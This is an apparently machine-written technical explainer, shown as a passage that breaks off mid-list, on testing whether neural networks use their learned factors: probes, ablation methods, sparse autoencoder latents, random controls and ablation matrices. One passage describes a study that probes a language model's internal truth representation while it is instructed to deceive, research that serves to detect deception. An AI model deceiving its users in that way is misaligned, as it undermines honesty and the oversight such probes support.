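# Testing whether a neural network needs its learned factors: ablation, probes and retraining

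## Factors, probes and the difference between carrying information and using it

A neural network computes its output in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers to the next. After training, that list often splits into parts that each seem to follow one property of the input, such as the tense of a sentence or the colour of an object. Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of trained networks, use ablation to test whether such a part matters. They overwrite the part while the network runs, without changing the network's weights, and measure what the network can no longer do.

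It is easy to conclude too much from an ablation result. A small classifier attached to the network may fail even though the information is still there, and a network that fails immediately after an ablation may recover with further training. The conclusion an ablation supports therefore depends on whether the classifier or the network failed, and on what the researcher allowed to change afterwards.

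### Representations and factors

A network's internal representation of an input x at a given layer is the list of numbers that the layer produces for x. For a layer with d units, this list is a vector h(x) with d entries, or a point in d-dimensional space. In transformers, the design behind current language models, researchers mostly look at the residual stream, a running sum that each layer takes its input from and adds its output to.

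A factor is a part of a representation that supposedly carries one variable, and a factorisation divides the whole representation into factors. The simplest candidate for a factor is a single unit, but a variable can also lie along a direction that combines several units. Suppose a small network receives pictures of a single object, either a square or a circle, in red or green, and its middle layer has two units. The first unit gives +1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and the second gives +1 for red and −1 for green. Each unit is then a factor. If training had instead rotated the axes by 45 degrees, a red square would give (1.4, 0), a green circle (−1.4, 0), a green square (0, 1.4) and a red circle (0, −1.4). Neither unit would then follow shape or colour alone, but both variables could still be recovered from directions. The sum of the two units, divided by 1.4, gives the shape, and the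 first minus the second, divided by 1.4, gives the colour.

Real networks look more like the turned version. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how single units often respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, possibly because networks store more concepts than they have units. Researchers therefore usually describe a factor by a direction, a fixed vector φ, and measure its strength as a single number by projecting h(x) onto φ. On the strongest version of this view, the whole state is a weighted sum of such directions, h(x) ≈ α₁(x)φ₁ + α₂(x)φ₂ + …, and the list of directions is the factorisation. The survey treats this as an approximation that holds in some settings. Some variables seem instead to lie on curved surfaces or to spread over several interacting subspaces.

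Researchers work with four main kinds of factor. One is a single direction from a probe, a classifier that predicts a variable from the state. For example, to find a colour direction, a researcher labels some inputs by colour, trains a linear classifier on the corresponding states, and takes its weight vector as the direction. The result depends on the fitting method. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compared ordinary least squares with ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights. In a finite sample, even a direction that the network ignores correlates slightly with the target because of noise. The least-squares probes predicted their target well, but interventions along their directions did not have the effect expected if the network used those directions. The ridge probes mostly passed that test when the researchers chose the penalty by the effect of interventions.

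A variable with many values seldom lies along a single line in activation space, so its factor is usually a subspace of two or more dimensions. A linear probe for K classes has K weight vectors, but its answer depends only on the differences between them, which span at most K − 1 dimensions. For a colour variable with twelve values, they span at most eleven.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds factors without labels. It is a separate model that learns to approximate a state h as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large set, h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, so most of the coefficients f are zero for any one input. These coefficients are the SAE's latents, and researchers typically name a latent after looking at the inputs on which it is large. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used 16,384 latents for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google.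 The reconstructed states had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the originals, where 1 would mean the same direction, so the SAE missed some of the information in the layer.

Designers can also build factors into the architecture. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a fixed list of human-named concepts and then computes its answer from that list alone. Some vision networks have a small set of vectors, called slots, and training encourages each slot to represent one object. Some generative models have latent variables that training encourages to vary independently. The name a designer gives to part of a network is still a hypothesis about what information that part carries. Bottleneck models lose accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete, and Barez and colleagues note that a later design, which represents each concept with a whole vector, recovers the accuracy but lets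 other information leak in.

The survey's definition of a "feature" requires it to causally affect what the model does. "Factor" is a looser term that leaves open whether anything in the network depends on the part, which the tests are meant to determine.

### Reading a variable with a probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared a probe to a thermometer, which takes a reading at one place and leaves the network as it was. To train one, a researcher runs the network with its weights fixed on inputs whose label is known, stores the state h for each, and fits

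p = softmax(Wh + b).

Here W is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of offsets, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. Fitting adjusts W and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. For a linear probe this problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best, and the result does not depend on a lucky training run. The usual score is the probe's accuracy on inputs not used in fitting.

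A probe's accuracy means little without the chance level, which is the accuracy of a guess that ignores the network's state. The chance level is 50 per cent for two equally common classes, but much higher when one class dominates, because always guessing that class is usually right. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) reports both numbers for BERT, a 2018 language model that fills in missing words. A probe for named entities, such as people, places and organisations, scored 93.5 per cent, while always guessing the most common label would have scored 86.1. A probe for a word's grammatical relation to the rest of its sentence scored 76.0, against a chance level of 11.4. The entity probe closed about half of the gap between chance and a perfect score, and the grammar probe closed nearly three quarters, so the grammar probe's result is stronger evidence that BERT carries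 the information being probed for, despite the lower score.

A probe's accuracy needs to be compared with more than chance. Alain and Bengio put probes on an untrained network for handwritten digits, and the random layers alone reduced the probes' error from 8 per cent to 2. For this reason, some researchers also train probes on a randomised copy of the network, a practice Belinkov (2021) discusses in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method.

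Probe accuracy shows how well a classifier of the probe's type can read a variable from a layer, not how much information the layer holds. Alain and Bengio's own results illustrate the difference. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99 per cent at the input to 31 per cent near the top. Yet a layer cannot add information about the picture that its own input lacked, so the raw pixels already held all the information about the picture that later layers had. (This is the data processing inequality: if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), where I is mutual information.) The deeper layers put that information into a form that a linear classifier could use. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that the variable is absent.

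Even when a probe succeeds, its accuracy may come more from its own training than from the network's representations. To measure this for part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe could then do well only by recognising words and memorising their tags. On the states of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 on the random ones, while a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, which is 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. Because the larger probe can learn random tags almost as well as real ones, its high score on the real tags is weak evidence that ELMo's states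 encode grammar.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probes need controls but objected to control tasks, which give each word a single fixed tag. The best strategy in such a task is pure memorisation, whereas in real English a word like "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. Researchers have mostly responded by fitting the control to the problem. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a state's position in a chain of reasoning might reveal the answer, so one control shuffles the true labels among states from the same position. All 50 of the main probes outperformed this control.

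In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) argue that a probe's score is hard to interpret because a variable can affect it in three ways: through the data used to train the network, the labels used to train the probe, and the labels used to test the probe. Only the first concerns what the network learned.

### Readable but unused

A network may make no use of a variable even when controls confirm that the variable is present in its state. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested this with networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some networks trained only on pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help them choose an answer. Others trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs. Probes for tense scored 78 to 83 per cent on the past-only networks and 80 to 83 per cent on the ordinary ones,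 against a chance level of 50.

Most of this tense information seems to have come from the word vectors, which were taken from an earlier training run on other text. In networks that started from random word vectors, probes for tense reached only 60 to 63 per cent. Nothing in the networks' own training favoured removing this information. A probe cannot distinguish such leftovers from a variable the network's answer depends on, because the probe's training never involves the network's later layers.

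### Taking the factor away

Ablation does involve the later layers. In the network for shapes and colours, let the middle layer come after layer 3, and let the network name what it sees. The researcher runs the same red square through it twice:

```
intact run:   picture → layers 1–3 → (shape +1, colour +1) → layers 4–6 → "red square"
ablated run:  picture → layers 1–3 → (shape +1, colour  0) → layers 4–6 → "?? square"
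```

This is a zero-ablation, since it sets the factor's value to zero. The picture and all the weights are the same in both runs, so any change in the output comes from that one number. The readout can be the network's own answer, as here, or a probe on a later layer. Almost any damage to a state can hurt performance, so researchers usually repeat the experiment with a matched random control and compare the results. The control ablates random directions instead of the factor, equal to it in number or in variance.

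Tiwari and colleagues used ablation to test a probe that reads truth from Gemma's states. The model answered "True" or "False" to factual statements under an instruction to deceive. The researchers ranked the SAE latents first by how closely each latent's direction aligned with the probe's weights, then by how strongly a small change in the latent affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 2 latents were in the top 16 of both rankings. Removing 16 latents that ranked high in both flipped 13 per cent of the model's answers, compared with 6 per cent for 16 that ranked high only in the first ranking and 1 per cent for 16 random latents. Removing the latents that ranked high only in the first ranking changed the probe's output the most.

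The separation is a matter of degree. Latents that only the probe favoured still affected the answers more than random ones did. On held-out statements, with 28 latents in each set, the figures were 12.2, 8.5 and 1.0 per cent. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of a recurrent network for puzzles, reports a more extreme case. Linear probes could read the puzzle's constraints from the network's states, but the directions they found mattered no more to its computation than random directions did.

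### From lesions to interventions

This reasoning is much older than neural networks. In 1861 the French physician Paul Broca examined the brain of a patient who had lost almost all speech, found damage in the left frontal lobe, and concluded that speech depends on that region. Later experimenters deliberately damaged the brains of animals. In the 1920s Karl Lashley removed pieces of cortex from rats that had learned a maze and found that their loss of the skill depended more on how much he removed than on where he removed it, which was early evidence that one part of the cortex can cover for another.

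Belinkov traces the first probing studies of artificial networks to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on word vectors. From 2016 on, the method spread to translation systems, sentence encoders and image classifiers, and for some years it was used mainly to catalogue which properties could be read from which layers. Researchers then began to intervene on the states they probed. In 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for singular and plural to alter a language model's states as it ran, and the model became better at making verbs agree with their subjects. Around 2020, the emphasis moved to removing properties, above all with amnesic probing, in which Elazar and colleagues deleted a property from BERT's states and measured the effect on its word predictions. They found that a property's probe accuracy did not predict how much deleting it hurt those predictions. By 2026, a survey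 by Barez and colleagues listed "the model uses P" among the inappropriate conclusions to draw from a probe alone.

### Three questions about one ablation

Suppose the network in the shapes and colours example has a third unit in its middle layer, which tracks brightness. Red objects in the pictures tend to be a little darker than green ones. A researcher sets the colour unit to zero.

A factor is causally necessary for a readout if the readout, trained on the intact network, fails when the factor is removed and everything else stays the same. For example, a colour probe at layer 6 might score 100 per cent before the ablation and 50 per cent, which is chance, afterwards. This result would establish necessity only for that probe in that network. A shape probe at the same layer may still score 100 per cent, and the network's own answers may be affected more or less than either probe's.

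The old probe's failure at layer 6 does not show that the middle layer has lost its information about colour, because the probe depends on a format that the ablation destroyed. A new probe, trained on the ablated states of the middle layer, might use the difference in brightness and get 80 per cent right. Some information about colour would then remain, in a part of the state that the old probe did not use. If the old probe had kept its accuracy, that would have shown that colour survived in the middle layer, provided no connection bypasses that layer, because later layers cannot add information about the picture.

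In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) criticises the common practice of deleting the direction that a probe found, seeing the network's accuracy fall, and concluding that the network needed the variable. Jiang argues that this shows only that the network is fragile to the loss of one direction, and reserves the word "necessity" for the claim that the network cannot do its task once the variable is unavailable. The word therefore has two meanings in this literature, and readers have to check in each case what is supposed to be necessary, and for what.

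To test whether a network could do the task without the factor after retraining, a researcher can keep the colour unit at zero and continue training. If only layers 4 to 6 are trained, they have only brightness to use, and accuracy on colour will stop near 80 per cent. If layers 1 to 3 are trained too, they can learn to put colour into the brightness unit, and accuracy may return to 100 per cent. Both are cases of recoverability, which means that training something after the removal brings back a variable or an ability. The two figures differ only because different layers were trained, so a researcher who claims recoverability has to state what was trained.

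Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) draw a similar distinction in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* for causal probing, in which researchers use a probe to edit a model's state and then observe its output. Critics of these methods had mostly tested whether a model could be fine-tuned (trained a little further) to use a property after it was removed. Canby and colleagues answer that causal probing aims to explain a model as it stands, so the question is whether the model already uses the property. The fine-tuning test is the relevant one for someone who wants to remove an ability from a model permanently.

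## How one factor is removed from a running network

To ablate a factor, a researcher attaches a small function, called a hook, to one layer. For each input, the hook receives the layer's state h and passes an altered state h′ to the later layers. What the experiment tests depends on how the hook computes h′ from h, and several of the choices involved are easy to overlook.

### Coordinates, directions and subspaces

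If the factor is a single unit, the hook sets that entry of h to zero and copies the rest. For unit i,

h′ = h − hᵢeᵢ,

where eᵢ is the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere.

If the factor lies along a direction w of length one, the hook measures how far the state extends along w, which is h·w, and subtracts that much of w:

h′ = h − (h·w)w.

After the ablation, h′·w is zero for every input. In the turned version of the shape-and-colour network, the colour direction is w = (0.71, −0.71). A red square has the state (1.41, 0) and a projection of 1, so the hook returns (0.71, 0.71). A green square has the state (0, 1.41) and a projection of −1, and it ends at the same point, so later layers receive the same state for both squares. Both circles end at (−0.71, −0.71), so the state still separates squares from circles. Real networks often store a variable along more than one direction,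 and Jiang found that fitting a new probe after this kind of ablation restored the probe's accuracy.

For a subspace of k dimensions, the researcher puts k perpendicular directions of length one into the columns of a matrix Q and computes

h′ = h − QQᵀh.

The directions have to be perpendicular to each other. A probe's weight vectors usually overlap, so subtracting the projection onto each one separately would remove the shared part more than once. Researchers therefore first compute a perpendicular set that spans the same subspace, for example with a singular value decomposition. Directions can also be chosen without a probe. Jiang also removed the directions along which the states vary most, to separate what the probe had found from the broad structure of the layer.

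### One latent of a sparse autoencoder

The obvious way to remove an SAE latent is to encode the state, set the latent to zero, decode, and pass the result on. But an SAE only approximates the state, so the decoded version differs from h even when the researcher removes nothing, and any drop in performance mixes the loss of the latent with the reconstruction error. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of which parts of a language model take part in a task, avoids this by adding the error back. With D for the decoder, f for the latents, and f′ for the same latents with number i set to zero,

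e = h − D(f), and h′ = D(f′) + e.

With f′ = f the formula returns h exactly. Because the decoder is linear, D(f) and D(f′) differ only by fᵢdᵢ, so the whole procedure reduces to

h′ = h − fᵢdᵢ.

Tiwari and colleagues subtracted their latents in this form. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), which works on image patches in a vision model, multiplies the latent by γ and adds only the resulting change to the original state, giving h′ = h + (γ − 1)fᵢdᵢ. Setting γ to 1 leaves the state unchanged, setting it to 0 removes the latent, and a negative γ reverses the sign of the latent's contribution.

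The short form applies to an SAE at a single layer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* inserts SAEs at many layers and keeps every error term at its value from the intact run. If an ablation at an early layer causes a change that a later SAE cannot fully represent, the fixed error term blocks the unrepresented part.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, keep the error out differently, by running the network on the full reconstruction D(f) and again on D(f′) and comparing the two outputs. The runs differ only in the latent, but both use approximate states, so the measured effect may differ from the effect in the original network.

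Removing a latent subtracts only its own contribution to the state, whereas projecting out its direction also removes any part of the other latents' contributions that lies along that direction. Suppose two latents have the directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and the values 2 and 1, which gives the state (2.6, 0.8). Removing the first latent leaves (0.6, 0.8), the second latent's full contribution, while projecting out d₁ leaves only (0, 0.8). Removing a latent whose value is zero changes nothing, however well its direction lines up with a probe. Tiwari and colleagues' ranking by direction did not account for this, so they also selected latents with a learned mask that uses both direction and activation.

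### Why zero is a choice

After a zero-ablation the later layers still receive a number, and nothing guarantees that they respond to zero as they would to a missing factor. The value of a factor even depends on how the researcher divides up the state. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, consider states that are sums of one vector per concept, such as a vector for the shape plus a vector for the colour. They prove that the sums do not determine the vectors. Adding a constant shift to all the vectors of one concept and subtracting it from all the vectors of another leaves every state as it was. Here are two ways to split the same four states of the shape-and-colour network:

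| | Square | Circle | Red | Green | Red square (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split A | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | (1, 1) |
| Split B | (1, 3) | (−1, 3) | (0, −2) | (0, −4) | (1, 1) |

Setting the colour vector of a red square to zero gives (1, 0) under split A and (1, 3) under split B. Under split B, the colour unit has three times its value for a red object, so the network may well still answer "red". Both splits describe the network equally well, so the difference between the two ablations comes entirely from the choice of split.

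Centring removes the ambiguity. The researcher subtracts from each colour vector the average over all colours, which is (0, 0) in split A and (0, −3) in split B. Both splits then give (0, 1) for red and (0, −1) for green. Uselis and colleagues prove that centred factors are unique whenever the states are exact sums of this kind, although the real vision models they tested had this structure only in part. The averages that the researcher subtracted add up to one constant vector, which stays in every state. For a single direction, the corresponding ablation is

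h′ = h − ((h − μ)·w)w,

where μ is the average state. It moves every state to the average position along w instead of to zero. Even then the average needs a definition. If 90 per cent of the pictures show red objects, the colour unit averages 0.8 over the pictures but 0 over the two colours.

In an attention layer, zeroing a factor can also change how the layer uses the other factors. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, built a network that gives each concept its own vector and combines the vectors with an attention head. The head computes a score for each concept, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and takes the weighted sum of the concepts' value vectors. A zeroed concept has a value vector of zero, so it adds nothing to the sum. Its score is also zero, but softmax turns that into e⁰ = 1 before dividing by the total, so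 the concept still takes a positive share of the weight.

If three concepts have scores of 2, 0 and 0, their weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Zeroing the top concept makes all three scores equal, so each weight becomes 0.33. Deleting that concept from the list would have given the other two 0.5 each. The ablation therefore removes the concept's own contribution and also multiplies the other weights by a common factor, here about three. Rountree and colleagues can still treat zero as a meaningful baseline because the head's projections have no bias terms and training pushes the vectors of absent concepts towards zero, conditions that few networks meet.

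### What to put in the factor's place

Once zero is only one option, the researcher has to choose a replacement. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), compare the common ones and add their own, optimal ablation, which uses whichever constant does the least harm. Each replacement answers a slightly different question:

| Ablation | Replacement value | Question it answers |
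|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What does the network do when this part outputs zero? |
| Mean | The average over inputs | What can it do with a typical value and no information about this input? |
| Resampled | The value from another, randomly chosen input | How far does the output follow this part when its value is wrong? |
| Counterfactual | The value from an edited copy of the same input | What does the edited detail contribute through this part? |
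| Optimal | The constant that gives the lowest loss | How well can the unchanged network do with no information from this part? |

In the shape-and-colour network, resampling sets the colour unit to +1 or −1. If the colours are equally common, a red square comes out as a green square about half the time and correctly otherwise. Mean ablation always sets the unit to 0, a value that no picture produces, so the answer depends on how the later layers respond to it.

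Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. It deletes information about the input that the later layers would have used, and only this damage measures the importance of the replaced part. A replacement can also insert false information, which they call spoofing, so that the network computes as if it had received a different input or reaches a combination of values that never occurred in training.

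Their optimal constant a* minimises the expected difference between the ablated network's output and the intact network's output on the task:

a* = argminₐ E[L(M(X; a), M(X))],

where M(X) is the intact output, M(X; a) is the output with the part held at a, and L is the loss. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do better. The loss of a randomly drawn replacement is an average of the losses of individual constants, and an average cannot be lower than the smallest number in it. In practice, Li and Janson start from the mean and search by gradient descent.

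They tested the method on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11.1 per cent as much loss as zero-ablation, 33.0 per cent as much as mean ablation and 17.7 per cent as much as resampling. By their argument, about nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from the zero itself, not from the missing information. The choice of ablation method also changed which components looked important. They used counterfactual ablation, which replaces the original names with random ones, as a reference because the edited sentence stays close to the original. Its ranking of components had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking from zero-ablation and 0.91 with the ranking from optimal ablation.

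When testing whether a part is causally necessary, it is safer to replace it with a value that does little damage, because a network that fails with a badly chosen value might have worked with a better one. Optimal ablation requires fitting the replacement constant, but the network's weights stay fixed. Other parts of the network can still compensate for the ablated part in the same run, which is called self-repair, so a small drop in performance does not prove that the part normally does little.

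### States the network never met in training

A replacement value can be ordinary on its own and still produce an unusual state because it does not fit the other values. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show this for a swap of one coordinate between two inputs. Suppose the states of one class fill a disc of radius r, and two inputs have states at (r, 0) and (0, r), measured from the centre. Replacing the second coordinate of the first state with that of the second gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. Their general proof covers every shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes, where swapping coordinates always gives another point in the box.

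A factor's average can also be a value that the factor never takes. If a network arranged the days of the week around a circle, their mean would be the centre, where no day lies.

Grant and colleagues also measured the problem for three common methods, one of which replaces states with SAE reconstructions. With all three, the altered states differed more from natural states than natural states differ from one another. Such a shift can be harmless. If the next weight matrix W maps a change v in the state h to zero, then W(h + v) = Wh, and the change doesn't affect anything that depends on the state only through W. The shift is harmful when the altered state activates units that are inactive on every natural input. The output may then change for reasons unrelated to the factor, possibly even in the way the researcher predicted.

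*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the networks that score language models' answers, has an automatic check for this. It records the mean μ and covariance Σ of a component's values on ordinary inputs and computes the distance of an altered value a from them:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(a − μ)).

By default, the library flags values with D above 2 and classes a flagged value as harmful if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in output. A cut-off of 2 makes sense for a single number but not for a long vector. If a state has 768 entries and follows a normal distribution, ordinary states lie at a distance of about √768, or 28. Effect size is also a doubtful criterion for harm, since removing a factor the network needs has a large effect too.

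### The tensor, the layer and the token

A probe and an ablation at "the same layer" may act on different numbers. Jiang describes two examples. In Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, each block returns its own output and the running stream as separate tensors (arrays of numbers), and the state after the block is their sum. Code that stores only the stream reads the state one block too early. The error was 31 per cent of the state's length in the middle of the network and over 90 per cent at either end. In Pythia, a family of transformers, the last tensor in the standard list of hidden states is already normalised, whereas ablating the last block changes the state before normalisation. Jiang therefore had to drop one comparison at Pythia's last layer.

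Neither mistake produces an error message. Jiang's remedy is to read and write every state through one piece of code. A simple test is to write the stored state back unchanged, which should leave the output exactly the same.

The choice of which layer to ablate can be arbitrary. In one of Jiang's tasks, networks tracked how deeply a sequence of brackets was nested, and probes scored 100 per cent at two to four consecutive layers. The layer chosen for ablation then depended on how the code broke ties. In a four-layer Mamba, ablating the probe's direction reduced above-chance accuracy by 12 to 14 per cent at layer 2 but had no effect at layer 3. When results are averaged over training runs, this difference between layers looks like variation between networks. Jiang's rule is to use the shallowest layer whose probe accuracy is within half a percentage point of the maximum.

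Researchers often standardise each unit before fitting a probe, dividing it by its standard deviation σ. A probe direction w_z in the standardised space corresponds to w_z/σ in the original space, with the division done unit by unit. An ablation that skips this conversion removes a different direction from the one the probe used. The conversion also gives large weights to units that hardly vary.

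For example, suppose a layer has two independent units with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, and the probe weights them equally after standardising. In the original space, the probe's direction is (0.1, 10), or about (0.01, 1) after scaling to length one, and the variance along it is about 0.02. The layer's total variance is about 100, so the ablation removes about 0.02 per cent of it. If the network's output then stays the same, the most likely reason is that the ablation barely changed the layer's state.

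Jiang studied a pretrained Mamba that tracked whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones. Its probe direction carried on average no more variance than a random direction, and ablating it lowered accuracy by only 0.02 per cent. Most of the other networks' probe directions carried tens of times as much variance as random ones. Jiang does not interpret a single-direction ablation when the probe direction carries less than three times the variance of a random one.

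With text, the researcher also has to choose the token at which to ablate. An SAE latent is typically active at many tokens, and researchers usually measure its effect at the token where it is most active. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, points out that the choice of token then depends on the SAE being tested. He trained six SAEs on Gemma 2 2B from the same starting point, so that a given latent meant the same thing in each, and varied only details of the training. Between any two of them, the most active token was the same for only 13.9 per cent of latents, which is about four times the rate expected by chance but far too low for a fair comparison.

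When tokens were chosen separately for each SAE, 7.6 per cent of the variance in measured effects appeared to come from differences between SAEs on particular latents. When all six SAEs used the same tokens, that share fell to zero. On a second model, Gemma 3 1B, it fell from 11.9 per cent to either 2.4 or 6.3 per cent, depending on the rule for picking the shared tokens. The token accounted for 67.4 per cent of the variance, more than anything else in the comparison. A larger collection of text made the problem worse because it contained more tokens on which the SAEs could differ.

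The marker at the start of a text needs separate treatment. Its state is so unusual that including it lowered the share of variance one SAE explained from 0.86 to −3.5. For images, *From Activation to Intervention* edits the smallest set of patches that contains at least 80 per cent of a latent's total activation, with a minimum of four, to avoid relying on a single location.

### Matched random controls

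The simplest matched random control removes as many random dimensions as the ablation itself does. Jiang reports the damage from each as a relative drop,

(clean accuracy − ablated accuracy) / (clean accuracy − chance),

which is 0 when the ablation has no effect and 1 when accuracy falls to chance. In a small transformer that tracked bracket depth, removing 32 of a layer's 128 dimensions along directions found by probes gave a relative drop of 0.83, while 32 random dimensions gave 0.04. With 100 dimensions the figures were 0.93 and 0.59. The damage from the probes' directions had hardly grown, but most of it no longer distinguished them from random ones. The safe number of dimensions also varies between designs. In an LSTM, an older recurrent network, 32 random dimensions already gave a drop of 0.28.

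Subspaces of equal dimension can differ in variance. Suppose that an average direction in a layer has a variance of 1 and the colour probe's direction has a variance of 10. Ablating the probe's direction lowers accuracy from 95 to 65 per cent, and ablating a random direction lowers it by 0.2 points. The network may depend on colour, or it may lose accuracy when any direction with that much variance is removed. To find out, the researcher selects random directions with variances between 8 and 12. If ablating one of these lowers accuracy by 25 points on average, only 5 of the 30 points are specific to the colour direction, whereas if it lowers accuracy by 0.5 points, nearly all 30 are.

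Jiang drew 10,000 random directions for each network and kept the 200 whose variance was closest to the probe direction's, aiming for a match within 20 per cent. In the bracket transformer, ablating the probe's direction reduced performance by 64 per cent, compared with 0.0001 per cent for the matched directions. Ablating any of the 200 did less damage than ablating the probe's direction, which gives a p-value of (0 + 1)/(200 + 1), or about 0.005. The match may have been looser in some networks, because random directions rarely have tens of times the average variance and Jiang widened the range when fewer than 200 qualified. A researcher can get a closer match by mixing a high-variance direction with a low-variance one in the right proportion.

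SAE latents need a different kind of matching, because most of them are inactive on any given input. Tiwari and colleagues matched their random latents by number. In an SAE with 16,384 latents and 100 active at a time, a random set of 16 contains no active latent on about nine inputs in ten, so removing the set changes nothing on those inputs. A stricter control uses only active latents and compares removals of similar size.

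The length of the vector that an ablation subtracts can determine the result. In Noël's data, the median length was 3.6 for the rarest tenth of latents and 14.8 for the most frequent tenth. He compared the rarest latents of a trained SAE with equally rare ones from a randomised SAE. Ablating the trained latents changed the model's next-word probabilities about 0.7 times as much as ablating the random ones, but 1.7 times as much per unit of length removed.

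## Removing each factor in turn and scoring a frozen probe for every variable

To test a whole factorisation, researchers remove each factor in turn and measure how well they can still read every variable. This can show whether a factor carries more than the variable it is named after. For example, removing the colour unit might make shape unreadable too. A random control can't show this, because it only tests whether a factor matters more than an arbitrary direction does.

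### The matrix of accuracies

The readouts in this test are frozen probes, which the researcher trains on the intact network and then applies unchanged to the ablated states. Let A(j) be the accuracy of the frozen probe for variable j on the intact network, and A(i,j) its accuracy after the removal of factor i. The damage is the drop

D(i,j) = A(j) − A(i,j).

If factor 1 carries variable 1, factor 2 carries variable 2 and so on, a clean factorisation should produce large drops on the diagonal of this matrix (i = j) and none elsewhere. By contrast, ablating single units of the turned shape-and-colour network would lower both probes' scores. *SAE eval*, canrager's early code repository for such tests on sparse autoencoders, stores this matrix directly, with one accuracy for each pair of ablated and evaluated classes.

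In this example with invented numbers, the middle layer has units for shape, colour and brightness, and chance accuracy is 50 per cent for each probe.

| Unit removed | Shape probe | Colour probe | Brightness probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 96 | 90 |
| Shape | 52 | 95 | 90 |
| Colour | 97 | 61 | 78 |
| Brightness | 98 | 90 | 55 |

Removing the shape unit lowers the shape probe's score by 46 points and the other two probes' scores by at most 1, which is close to the clean pattern where only the matching probe gets worse. Colour and brightness are less well separated. Removing the colour unit lowers the colour probe's score by 35 points and the brightness probe's by 12, and removing the brightness unit lowers the colour probe's score by 6.

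The colour unit may carry some brightness information, or it may encode only colour and the 12-point drop may come from the probe's training data. If red objects in the pictures tend to be darker, a brightness probe can learn to rely on colour. To check, the researcher can train new probes on the intact network, using pictures in which colour and brightness vary independently. If the drop then disappears, it came from the data.

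Raw drops in accuracy can also be misleading when probes start at different levels above chance. The colour and brightness probes each lose 35 points on the diagonal, but the colour probe started 46 points above chance and the brightness probe only 40, so their relative drops are 0.76 and 0.88. Accuracy also does not reflect damage that leaves the probe's answers unchanged. If a probe answers "red" whenever its score is above 0, an ablation that lowers the score from 5 to 1 does not change its accuracy.

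### An early version with invented concepts

In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) used this kind of test to see whether networks build complex concepts from separable parts, as the philosopher Jerry Fodor held they must be built. Their synthetic images fell into 18 classes with made-up names such as "dax", each combining one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two edge styles. Five image networks converted the images into vectors. Linear probes identified the eight component concepts from each vector, and another linear classifier identified the class. Lovering and Pavlick fitted the probes and the ablation on only some of the classes and took their main results from the others.

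Two of their tests correspond to the matrix. The modularity test removes one concept from the vector and requires that the probe for that concept fail while the probes for the picture's other concepts still succeed. The causality test instead measures accuracy on the class name, which should fall to chance for classes that contain the removed concept and stay the same for all others.

The networks passed the modularity test but failed the causality test. In the main experiments, the class-naming classifier read the same vector as the probes, so no later computation in the network can explain the difference. More likely, the ablation removed only the most informative direction for each concept. A property with three values, such as layout, can take up two directions, and the class-naming classifier could use the one that remained. Lovering and Pavlick expected other removal methods to give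 different results and left the question of causality open. Their result also shows that A(i,j) depends on the probe as well as the variable, because two frozen readouts of one variable may use different directions and an ablation can disable only one of them.

### Targeted probe perturbation

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) condenses the matrix into a single score for a sparse autoencoder. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, introduced it, and Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, made it one of eight measures in a benchmark that they ran on more than 200 SAEs. The factor for a class is a small set of latents, and the procedure has four steps:

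1. Choose texts that each belong to exactly one of several related classes, and train one linear probe per class to separate it from the rest. SAEBench uses short biographies from five professions (accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker) and Amazon reviews from five product categories, with 4,000 texts for training and 1,000 for testing.
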